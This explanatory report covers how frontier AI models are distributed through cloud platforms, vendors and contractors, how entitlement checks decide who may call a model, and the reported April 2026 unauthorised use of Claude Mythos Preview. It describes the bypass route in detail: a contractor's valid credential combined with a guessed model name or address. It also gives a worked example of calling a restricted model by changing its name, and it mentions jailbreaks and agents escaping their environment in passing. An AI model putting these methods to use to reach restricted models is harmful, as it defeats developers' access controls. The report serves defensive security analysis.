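# Containing released frontier AI models against unauthorised access through partners and vendors

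## What is deployed when a frontier model is released, and who holds it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, able to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, but many more run them or provide access to them. A bank can buy Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, a programmer can use the same model inside GitHub's coding assistant, and a US nuclear weapons laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. In each case, an organisation other than the developer helps decide who can use the model.

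Unauthorised access is the use or possession of a model by people its developer has not approved. Containment means keeping these people out, detecting those who get in, and removing them. In April 2026, for instance, a small group used a contractor's environment to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

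### One request, there and back

Training a model produces a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without asking the developer. Running a model to answer requests is called inference. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves nothing to contain. For example, GitHub offers Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on infrastructure that GitHub manages with Microsoft, and sends no customer prompts to Moonshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their best models and instead sell the models' answers.

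Suppose an engineer at an insurance company wants a Claude model to review some code, and the company buys its models through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that sells access to AI models. The insurer has its own tenant on Azure, a separate area on a platform it shares with other customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, an administrator first creates a resource in the tenant to hold the security and billing settings, then creates a deployment inside that resource, which is one instance of a chosen model. Foundry then displays a key and an endpoint, the network address that receives requests.

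The engineer's program sends the code and a question to the endpoint, with a credential to prove who is asking. The credential can be the key, which works for anybody who has copied it, or a token from Microsoft's identity service, which typically expires after an hour. Foundry rejects the request if the credential is invalid or the caller's account lacks the necessary permission. An entitlement is a recorded permission for one account to call one particular model.

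A request that passes these checks reaches machines that already have the weights in memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the operator loads the weights into the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, when the service starts, and keeps them in memory for as long as it runs. The chips read the weights again for every step of every answer and never change them. The answer returns to the engineer as text, and a copy of the exchange may stay in someone's logs. Because the weights stay on the server, a developer can sell access to millions of people without giving any of them the model.

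The credential identifies an account, not the person using it. Even when a developer runs its own service, it may not own the machines or control access to the building they are in. Jain and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rent accelerators in other firms' data centres, where they control the software but not the hardware.

### Who holds what in each channel

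The simplest way to offer a model is through the developer's own API (application programming interface), which customers' programs use to send requests. The other channels involve at least one more company.

| Channel | Who runs the hardware | Who holds the weights | Who issues credentials | Who sees the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer, often on rented machines | Developer | Developer | Developer |
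| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon has a copy | Amazon and the customer's administrator | Amazon within limits; the developer only for some models |
| Google Vertex AI | Google | Google's platform has a copy | Google and the customer's administrator | Google within limits; not the developer |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Microsoft | Microsoft has a copy | Microsoft and the customer's administrator | Microsoft, mainly flagged requests; not OpenAI |
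| Microsoft Foundry, Claude models | Anthropic's service, on Azure or on its own infrastructure | Anthropic's service | Microsoft and the customer's administrator | Anthropic |
| Product built by others | Whichever host the product's maker uses | The host | The product's maker | The maker, and the host as far as contracts allow |
| Contractor's or tester's workspace | Usually the developer or a cloud host | Usually the same company | Developer to the firm, the firm to its staff | Developer or host, and the firm |
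| Customer's premises | Customer or a supplier | A copy sits in the customer's building | Customer | Customer alone, if the machine is offline |

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the clearest case of a developer handing its model to another company. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software that runs it into deployment accounts, one per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns these accounts, and the developer cannot enter them, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines. Customers with confidential data want this separation, but it also prevents the developer from detecting unauthorised users, so Amazon has to do it.

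Amazon's monitoring of Bedrock traffic depends on the model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and its staff may read what the checks flag. (Some large customers have an exemption until the end of 2026.) For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It passes none of this to the developers. However, a separate retention setting lets Bedrock share requests with a model's developer, and access to certain models requires it. Developers therefore don't see Bedrock traffic by default, but the parties can agree otherwise.

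A model sold through a cloud provider may be run by the provider or by the model's developer. A customer with an AWS account can also buy Claude through a separate service in which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. On Microsoft's Foundry, the company that watches for misuse depends on the model, even for customers with the same Azure contract. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, keeps them separate from OpenAI's own services and has its own employees review suspicious prompts. For Claude models, Anthropic operates the inference service, whichever company's infrastructure it uses, and reviews content that its safety systems flag.

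Google sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI alongside its own on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud receives the requests at its own endpoints and does not share prompts with the models' developers. Each customer's administrator grants staff access. Customers can log their prompts and answers, but Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says that turning on logging gives neither Google nor Anthropic access to the content. Investigators might therefore have to go to the customer first to find out what an unauthorised user had asked.

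Products built on a model lengthen the chain of companies between the user and the model. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sends requests for Claude models to Amazon, Anthropic or Google, and its users have accounts with GitHub. GitHub runs its own content filters on this traffic, and under its agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic retains nothing for most Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs so that its safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by how dangerous they look, can detect harmful use. Together with Amazon's 30-day rule for the Fable models, this suggests that the companies are less willing to let more capable models run unrecorded.

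Contractors and outside testers get a different kind of access. They label data, look for weaknesses or check a model before release. They usually need a login and a working environment for this, and they do not need the weights. The developer approves a firm, and the firm decides which of its people get access. Their access can begin before the public knows that the model exists.

In the last channel, the model runs in the customer's own building. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced the same kind of arrangement for Google's Gemini models, with a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. Google still manages the hardware in the connected version, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed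 Cloud*.

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, sells Gemini on machines owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the appliance holds the weights only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and it shuts down if anybody tampers with it. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that a tampered machine has to go back to a supplier. This is a seller's account of a product then in preview, and it doesn't establish that the appliance would withstand an attacker with physical possession of it and plenty of time.

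### Three things a developer can lose

A developer can lose control over a model's use, its outputs in bulk, or its weights. These losses differ most in what anyone can do about them afterwards.

The mildest kind of breach is unauthorised use, in which someone sends requests through an account that is not theirs, or that they should never have had, and gets answers. Whoever runs the account can stop this by closing it or cancelling the credential, but that does not undo what the intruder has already done. If they used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, they still know the flaw. How quickly the use can be stopped depends on who controls the account. On Bedrock, AWS suspends customers, so a model developer that notices something wrong has to go through AWS. With a product such as Copilot, the developer may see only GitHub's account, and cutting that off would cut off every user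 behind it.

Bulk collection of outputs also starts with requests through an account, but the collector wants the answers as training material. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, produces an imitation with some of the original's abilities. Closing the account stops further collection, but the collector keeps the saved answers and any model trained on them. The collector needs a great many answers, which helps the developer because gathering them takes time and leaves a pattern that somebody may notice.

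If someone steals the weights, the developer cannot cut them off by closing an account. The thief runs the copy without sending requests to the developer's endpoint, so the developer cannot block or log its use. The copy also lacks the filters that run beside the model on the developer's servers, and the thief can retrain it to drop its refusals. Jain and colleagues put the cost of reusing, adapting or reselling stolen weights at close to nothing compared with the cost of training. The thief does need hardware, but the Cirrascale appliance runs what Driggers calls "full blown Gemini" on one server with eight accelerators. A government or a well-funded criminal group could afford that.

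A customer with an air-gapped installation is only supposed to use the model, but the weights are on the customer's premises, and the developer cannot remotely switch off a machine that has no connection. VentureBeat reports that customers who never connect their servers get a new version of Gemini by having the whole server replaced.

### Why some releases stay restricted

Anyone with a payment card can buy access to most models. In a restricted release, the developer offers the model only to organisations on a list, and everyone else counts as unauthorised. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company released Claude Mythos Preview this way on 7 April 2026.

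Anthropic had found that the model could beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a few weeks the company used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

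Attackers can use a flaw like these until somebody repairs it. Repairs take weeks to write and install, but giving the model first to the people who maintain the software means they can repair many flaws before attackers have a tool of similar strength. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had noted two months earlier that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in cyber operations. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

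Anthropic expected other models to reach the same level before long, so the restriction could only help for a time. The company had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported about 150 further invitations in June, which would make some 200 organisations, each with its own staff and suppliers. In October Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program, a wider scheme in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access. It also moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

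A restricted release reduces the number of customers who can call the model, but not necessarily the number of companies that hold its weights. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API, Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry, the same channels Anthropic uses for its ordinary models. On Foundry, Anthropic serves the later Mythos models only from its own infrastructure and tells customers to use the short-lived identity tokens for them. This hosting rule probably has little to do with secrecy, since it also covers the Fable models, which anyone can buy access to.

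Unauthorised access is easy to confuse with two other problems. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The person who writes it may be a paying customer in good standing, so credential checks do not help, and the remedies are better training and better filters. The second is a model working as an agent that gets out of the environment its operators set up and into outside systems. No intruder is involved, and the operators have to limit what the model can reach. The problems overlap. For example, Anthropic's October programme gives approved security professionals models with fewer blocking filters, so a stranger who got hold of one of their accounts would have less need for a jailbreak.

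## How a platform decides who may call a model, and how that check fails

Before a model answers a request, the platform authenticates the credential by identifying the account it belongs to and checking that it is still valid. The platform then checks whether that account has an entitlement to the model named in the request, and returns an error if it doesn't.

The error codes show where a request failed. For Claude models on Foundry, Microsoft lists error 401 for a wrong or expired key, 403 for a caller who lacks permission, and 404 for a wrong address or deployment name. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* likewise has separate entries for a key AWS has no record of, a caller who lacks permission, and a model AWS cannot find.

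*Bedrock IAM Permissions Help*, a customer's post on AWS's support forum, quotes the error message from a refused request. It includes the caller's user name, the action they tried, the model they wanted and the reason for the refusal, which was that "no identity-based policy allows" that action. AWS had verified who the caller was but refused the request because nobody had given them permission.

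Developers can easily build a service that authenticates callers but never checks which models they are allowed to use. It seems to work in normal use, because paying customers get answers and callers without a key get errors. The flaw appears only when someone with a valid key requests a model they aren't allowed to use.

On a cloud platform, the customer's administrator decides which employees can call which models. For a restricted model, someone outside the company also has to approve the customer. When a customer checks a model's status in Bedrock, the response gives separate values for the licence agreement, authorisation, entitlement and region, according to AWS's *Request access to models*.

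### A valid key and a guessable name

Suppose an AI company, Northgate, sells a model named harrier-3 and has just released harrier-4 to twelve approved security firms. It serves both models from the same endpoint. Priya works for a contractor that labels data for Northgate and has an API key so she can use harrier-3. She reads about harrier-4 in the news, changes the model name in her program to harrier-4 and sends a request.

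Northgate's platform finds that Priya's key is valid and passes her request to whichever model she specified, so she gets an answer from harrier-4. She hasn't stolen a password or broken any encryption, and in the logs her request looks like ordinary traffic from a known contractor.

The platform could stop Priya by adding one check after it authenticates her key. It would look for an entry that pairs her account with harrier-4 and refuse the request if there isn't one. Her key would still work for harrier-3.

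Several seemingly stronger measures would not have helped. A key that expires after an hour, or a login that needs a code from her phone, would give Northgate better proof that the caller is Priya, which was never in doubt. A cap on requests per minute would only slow her down. Northgate could cancel her key, but that would also end her legitimate work, and another contractor could still do what she did.

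The lookup has to refuse by default, since nobody will have written a rule for a brand-new model. AWS warns that if the administrator of a customer's AWS account only forbids an employee to subscribe to one named model, the employee still gets "access to any newly added models by default". AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* therefore recommends blocking every model except those on an approved list.

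Entitlements also have to be narrow. If Priya's employer were one of the twelve approved firms, and Northgate recorded the entitlement for the whole firm, the lookup would let her in along with the firm's security testers. It would also let in a thief who had stolen an approved tester's key. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) reports a route into Claude Mythos Preview similar to Priya's, which combined a contractor's access with an educated guess at where the model was hosted.

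### Why hiding the name is not enough

If Northgate had given harrier-4 a long random name, Priya would probably not have guessed it that evening. But engineers at all twelve firms need the name to use the model, so it ends up in their code, configuration files, logs and error messages. Northgate can withdraw one person's entitlement without affecting anyone else, whereas the only way to stop a known name from working is to change it, which would break every approved user's programs.

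The big platforms mostly don't try to keep model names secret. AWS's public page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the restricted model's name, its endpoint address and a short sample program that calls it. Anthropic's list of models on Bedrock includes the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 directly below Claude Fable 5.1, with a column showing which is open to everyone. On Google's platform, the model's name is part of a web address whose pattern Google Cloud publishes. This is harmless as long as the platform checks each caller's entitlements, because an outsider who runs the sample program should get an error.

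Secrecy does help a little when a company wants to hide that a model exists. In a forum post titled *Request*, a developer who wanted access to preview versions of Gemini quoted Google's refusal, a 404 error saying that the model "was not found or your project does not have access to it". Someone guessing model names can't tell from this error whether a model exists, whereas separate errors for missing and forbidden models could confirm a guess. The drawback is that honest customers can't tell whether they mistyped the name or lack permission.

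### What the three clouds require

For most models, there is hardly any check on who may call them. AWS used to make customers switch on each Bedrock model by hand, but the models are now on by default. The first call to another company's model starts a subscription in the background. AWS says calls may go through for up to 15 minutes while it finalises the subscription, then start to fail if the customer does not meet the conditions.

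Once one person has enabled a model, other users in the account no longer need purchasing rights to call it. Cancelling the agreement does not permanently withdraw access, because the next call creates a new agreement. An administrator who wants to block a model has to write an explicit rule against it.

Anthropic asks first-time Bedrock customers to fill in a form with their intended use and a website. The form records who the customer claims to be but does little to restrict access, because AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits it, and one submission from an organisation's main account covers all its other accounts. AWS is stricter in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work, where customers switch on models manually and their answers on the form determine whether they get access to Anthropic's.

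By contrast, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) included no form to fill in. AWS's account teams contacted the organisations on an initial allow-list. AWS made the model available in one region, Northern Virginia, through an endpoint to which Anthropic's form does not apply. It therefore relied almost entirely on the allow-list to keep other AWS customers out.

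A vice-president of Google's cloud division announced a similar arrangement on the same day, 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) described a private preview for "a select group of Google Cloud customers". Within a customer's organisation, one role lets an employee enable models from companies other than Google, and a separate permission lets them send prompts. The organisation can also set a policy on which models its staff may use.

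Google appears to record access by project, its unit for one separate piece of a customer's work. In *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)*, Carlos_Rossi_Souto reported that a project with working access to Claude Sonnet 5 got a 404 error for Claude Opus 5 in the same region. The reply on the forum was to contact a sales representative. The error can mean that the model is missing or that the project lacks permission, so the post doesn't establish the cause, but a customer would see this error if the platform checked access to each model separately.

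Access to the Mythos models on Foundry is "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion", so Microsoft only enforces the developer's decision. Protection for the same model also differed between platforms. Microsoft accepts only its own identity tokens for the Mythos models, whereas AWS, in its sample instructions for Mythos Preview, tells customers to generate a long-term key.

Foundry has several other conditions that can keep a customer out, though most of them are about billing and supply:

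- Claude models require a paid subscription in a country where Anthropic sells them. Student, free-trial and credit-only accounts do not qualify.
- Customers can deploy the models in only two regions, one in the United States and one in Sweden.
- For Claude Fable 5, Microsoft set the default pay-as-you-go quota at zero requests per minute, so a customer could find the model in the catalogue and still had to ask for a higher quota before using it.

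Microsoft sets its own rules for the models it sells directly, such as OpenAI's. All Azure customers can use most of them, but Microsoft designates some as Limited Access and requires customers to submit a registration form to use them. Customers also need approval to turn off content filters or modify abuse monitoring, and Microsoft considers only those who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. This approval is also an entitlement, but it covers how the platform filters and monitors a model, not which models the customer can call.

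Approval for one model often carries over to the next. When OpenAI's gpt-5-codex reached Azure in September 2025, Microsoft automatically gave access to customers it had already approved for restricted models such as gpt-5. AWS (2026) offered Claude Mythos 5 to customers who already had Mythos Preview. This saves everyone a second application, but a mistaken approval, or one that should have lapsed, can give the wrong people a newer model. Such an error would be serious for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers. Anyone could buy Fable 5, so approval determined whether a customer could use the model without those classifiers.

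### Unreleased OpenAI models in Codex

Developers can also expose models in their own products, with no cloud platform or contractor involved. OpenAI did this at least twice in spring 2026 in Codex, its coding assistant.

On the evening of 2 March, Codex blocked a request from the journalist Corey Noles on cybersecurity grounds. OpenAI had recently added such safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model. The error message Noles saw contained a long internal name beginning with "gpt-5.4", a model that OpenAI had not announced. In *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*, Noles (2026) adds that other users reported nearly identical names, that two proposed changes to Codex's public code mentioned GPT-5.4, and that OpenAI removed those references within hours. Noles also reports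 that an OpenAI employee posted a screenshot of the model and then deleted it.

This is good evidence that the name leaked, but much weaker evidence that Noles used the model. Noles thought the answers had become faster and more thorough, but conceded that this might be a placebo effect. Noles also took the internal name as a sign that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.4 on a sample of users. If that guess is right, OpenAI deliberately gave those users access to the model, and only the name was released by accident.

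The second exposure, seven weeks later, may have gone further. On 22 April PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that Codex's model menu had briefly listed GPT-5.5 and several internal models, with names such as oai-2.1, arcanine and glacier-alpha, for some Pro users. Some users reportedly sent prompts before the entries disappeared. One developer claimed that GPT-5.5 took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours.

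The accounts rest mostly on screenshots from social media, and they conflict:

- **Who saw it.** PiunikaWeb has some Pro users seeing the menu. Universe of AI, a newsletter, has GPT-5.5 appearing as the default model for all users, free and paid.
- **How long it lasted.** PiunikaWeb's account has users squeezing in a prompt before access vanished. King of Computer Media's *About to Be Released?* (2026), from a Taiwanese technology site, has OpenAI pulling the models "within hours".
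- **Why it happened.** Universe of AI attributes it to a routine test. King of Computer Media quotes a Reddit user's guess that staff had put an internal test environment into the live product, and further down the article presents much the same explanation as fact. Others suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was hinting at a release that Thursday.

The number of articles about this is weak evidence, because articles can share a source. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* (2026), for example, takes its account from PiunikaWeb. OpenAI could settle the matter, but King of Computer Media reports that the company reset users' Codex quotas and issued no formal statement about the cause.

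The claims that people used the models deserve more doubt than the claims about the menu. King of Computer Media illustrates the hands-on tests with posts dated 19 and 20 April, before the reported exposure, so those posts probably describe something else. A user who picks a name from a menu also has no easy way to confirm which model answered. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so anyone who reached it through the menu got it about a day early. The internal models were not part of that release, so access to them would have been a more serious lapse.

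A menu only controls what users see. If OpenAI's servers checked each account's entitlements and refused requests for the internal models, the mistake leaked little more than a list of names. If users got answers from those models, either the servers did not check or the mistake that changed the menu also changed the entitlements. The published accounts don't show which happened. There may have been a similar mistake in May. The vendor blog WaveSpeed reported that a user briefly found a reference to GPT-5.6 in Codex's routing data, but that report concerns only a name.

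Codex users can call a model without selecting it from the menu. On the day GPT-5.5 came out, the programmer Simon Willison published a small tool that sends prompts to the Codex service using a subscriber's own login, with the model's name typed in by hand. OpenAI's staff had publicly welcomed this kind of use. Willison (2026) points out in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* that OpenAI had left GPT-5.5 out of its ordinary API that day, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards". A subscriber's program could still reach the model through Codex. Since users can write their own software to call the service, the entitlement check has to run on OpenAI's servers.

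## The access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders began using it. They seem to have relied on one member's access as a contractor and a correct guess at where Anthropic had put the model. Nearly everything publicly known about their method comes from one participant, the anonymous source for Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

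### Two earlier leaks

Fortune broke the news of Mythos before Anthropic announced it, after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the lapse to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software used to publish web pages. A leaked blog post described "a step change" in performance and warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could cope with.

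This leak gave people who hunt for unreleased models a name to look for and a good reason to look. It did not let anybody use the model, and the published accounts do not connect it to the group's later guess. A user of the forum LessWrong, tymoteusz, thought Anthropic had made a similar mistake both times, since outsiders found first the blog post and then the model at addresses they were not supposed to know.

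The second leak came from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give AI companies feedback on their models. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format. This was a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other companies install to get into all of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to target Mercor. Tom's Hardware also blames fake security credentials that LiteLLM allegedly got from another supplier, Delve, but does not explain how these would have let an attacker in.

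Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it; breached.company's *Mythos Inside* dates the confirmation to 31 March. The extent of the theft is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers took around four terabytes, including job candidates' personal information. The attackers claimed to have source code, databases and data about Mercor's private network, according to *Mythos* (Kyars, 2026), a blog post based on press reports. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and several groups of users sued.

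The only part of this data that matters for the Mythos incident is the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models, which Bloomberg's source said the breach had revealed. A company that works with Anthropic's models needs to know where they are, so it isn't surprising that Mercor's files contained this.

Bloomberg reports that Mercor's data helped the group work out an address, but that their permission to use Anthropic's models came from a company it chose not to name. Since Bloomberg does name Mercor, the two are probably different companies. The subtitle of *Mythos Inside* mentions "Mercor's backdoor", which can give the impression that the group got into Mythos through Mercor. The Discord group also doesn't appear to have taken part in the theft, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to other hackers.

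### The contractor's access and the guess

The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members swapped information about unreleased AI models. Gizmodo reports that they used bots to search for clues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group tried several ways of reaching Mythos before one worked, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026).

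One member of the group already had legitimate access to Anthropic's systems. A company had hired this person on contract to evaluate Anthropic's models, and had given them access to the models and to software for testing them. The group then used what it knew about the locations of earlier models to make "an educated guess about the model's online location", according to the Bloomberg report that tymoteusz quotes.

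Access required both a credential and the model's address. An outsider who guessed the address would have had no credential to send with the request. The contractor had a credential, but apparently nobody had told them where the new model was. Kyars compares the contractor's access to a key to a building, and the naming format to a map showing that the rooms have predictable names.

The access also depended on a third failure, in which the system accepted the contractor's credential for a model the contractor wasn't supposed to use. Kyars concludes that Anthropic or its vendor had tied permission too loosely to the vendor's environment or to the evaluation account. This is an inference from the outcome, though it is hard to see how the reported route could have worked otherwise. It doesn't establish whether the system had no entitlement check for Mythos Preview or had one that approved everyone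 at the vendor because some staff there were meant to test the model.

Descriptions of the guess became more specific as the story spread. Bloomberg's source spoke of an "online location". The Next Web called it a URL, and Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Underhill that the users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". These may describe the same act, since on some platforms the model's name is part of the address. But Fry had no inside knowledge, and Kyars found no credible public source that gives the address or name.

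It is also unclear how several people came to use one contractor's access. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the credentials of the contractor, who was a member, which suggests a shared login. Tom's Hardware says the contractor opened the model to "colleagues", which sounds like other staff at the vendor, whereas Bloomberg describes members of a Discord channel. If they all used one login, Anthropic could have shut them out by cancelling it, and its logs might show what looked like one contractor working at odd hours from several places. Separate accounts would mean a bigger failure, but nobody has reported any.

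Over the next two weeks the group regularly used Mythos for simple jobs such as building websites. They avoided cybersecurity, and Tom's Hardware reports that they did this to keep Anthropic from noticing them and cutting off their access.

### How good the evidence is

Bloomberg published its report on the evening of 21 April. It relied on one person, who asked for anonymity "for fear of reprisal" and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

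This person seems to have been the contractor whose access the group used. The passage tymoteusz quotes says "the person also has permission to access Anthropic models", and Gizmodo reads the report the same way. If so, the source witnessed the most important parts first-hand, but also had a strong reason to describe the episode as harmless, since they had probably broken their contract and could face a lawsuit or worse.

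The live demonstration to a Bloomberg reporter is the best evidence that the group had access, because a working model is harder to fake than a screenshot. But an observer can't easily tell which model is answering, and Bloomberg's published account doesn't explain how its reporter checked. The demonstration also can't show when the access began or what the group had already done with it.

The many other articles add little to this evidence, because they took their facts from Bloomberg. That is probably also why Kyars finds the chain of sources "unusually clean".

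Anthropic's statement supports part of the account. The company told Bloomberg it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through one of its vendor environments, and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Anthropic did not confirm that the access had happened, and it could have taken the detail about the vendor from Bloomberg's questions. But if Anthropic had been able to see from its logs that the story was false, it would have had good reason to say so.

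The second half of the statement calls for some caution too. Anthropic had only just begun to look, or at least gave no sign of having finished, so the finding of "no evidence" was provisional. It also concerned a different question from the one most readers cared about. If the vendor's environment was where people could use Mythos, an intruder could do a lot of damage with the model without leaving that environment.

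| Claim | What supports it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos Preview when it spoke to Bloomberg | Live demonstration and screenshots | Very likely true |
| The access ran through a vendor's environment | The participant; Anthropic was investigating the same route | Likely true |
| The access began on 7 April | The participant, perhaps with dated screenshots | Plausible |
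| Mercor's data revealed the naming format | The participant; Mercor confirmed a breach, but not this detail | Plausible |
| The group also reached other unreleased Anthropic models | The participant | Uncertain |
| Nobody in the group used Mythos for cyberattacks | The participant | Uncertain |
| The access had no effect outside the vendor's environment | Anthropic's first statement | Provisional |

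The claim about other unreleased models comes from Bloomberg. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) quotes The Verge attributing it to Bloomberg's report, and The Decoder traces it to the same anonymous source. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, adds that the group used these models "regularly", but the passage he quotes doesn't support that word.

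If the claim of access to several unreleased models is true, the vendor's environment, or Anthropic's way of granting access to it, had for some time let contractors reach models they weren't assigned. That would be more serious than a mistake with one model on a busy launch day, and Anthropic would have had to search months of old logs as well as two weeks of new ones.

### After 21 April

It isn't clear when the group lost its access. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had it, but attributed this to Bloomberg, whose information was at least two days old by then. Anthropic could presumably have closed the route within hours of identifying the vendor, and probably did, but its published statement gives no date.

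Coverage over the following weeks mostly recorded what Anthropic had not disclosed. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that the vendor remained unidentified and that the Reserve Bank of Australia was discussing the possible effects on the financial system with other regulators. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* added that Anthropic had not disclosed how widely or for how long the group had used the system, or whether anyone had found software flaws with it. By 29 April, *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos*, from the small technology site devtake, treated the access as confirmed, which went further than Anthropic had. In early May, the security consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions still described the investigation as ongoing and reported no new statement.

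There is no known later public account of the cause, the vendor, the cut-off or the result of the investigation.

Anthropic continued the restricted release. Each organisation it invited in June had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These requirements may not have been a response to the April access, since a company might well set them anyway. They also apply to organisations joining Glasswing, whereas the reported access came through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Anthropic did not withdraw the preview model either. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, still had it in mid-June, after a US export order had shut down other versions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

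### Does it follow that states had access too?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the approved companies, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He also said that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China".

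Keeping the list of partners short is sensible in general, but it doesn't fit the reported route very well. The contractor's access came from evaluating Anthropic's models, and nothing published suggests that it came through a Glasswing partner. If it didn't, a shorter list would not have kept the group out, and Anthropic would have had to restrict what its own suppliers could reach.

The argument about China is an inference from how easy the access was. It has some force, because intelligence services have more money and patience than the members of a Discord channel, and they can recruit a contractor or steal one's password. The naming format was no longer much of an obstacle, because the people who stole data from Mercor had it and could have passed it on. Daring Fireball makes the same argument about Russia, North Korea and Iran. Bloomberg also asked in its report whether anyone else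 was using Mythos without permission, in a passage that bubbles.town (2026) reproduces.

But the group already had a member with working access to Anthropic's models, at a vendor whose environment accepted that access for Mythos. A foreign intelligence service would have needed someone in a similar position, or that person's credentials, while the fault still existed. This may well have happened, though neither Lindner nor Gruber offers any evidence that it did. A state that had succeeded would have kept quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence against it.

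"Breached" here means that someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos. None of the reports suggests that anybody copied the weights, and the route they describe would not have led to the weights. A state that got in the same way would have lost access to Mythos once Anthropic closed the route.

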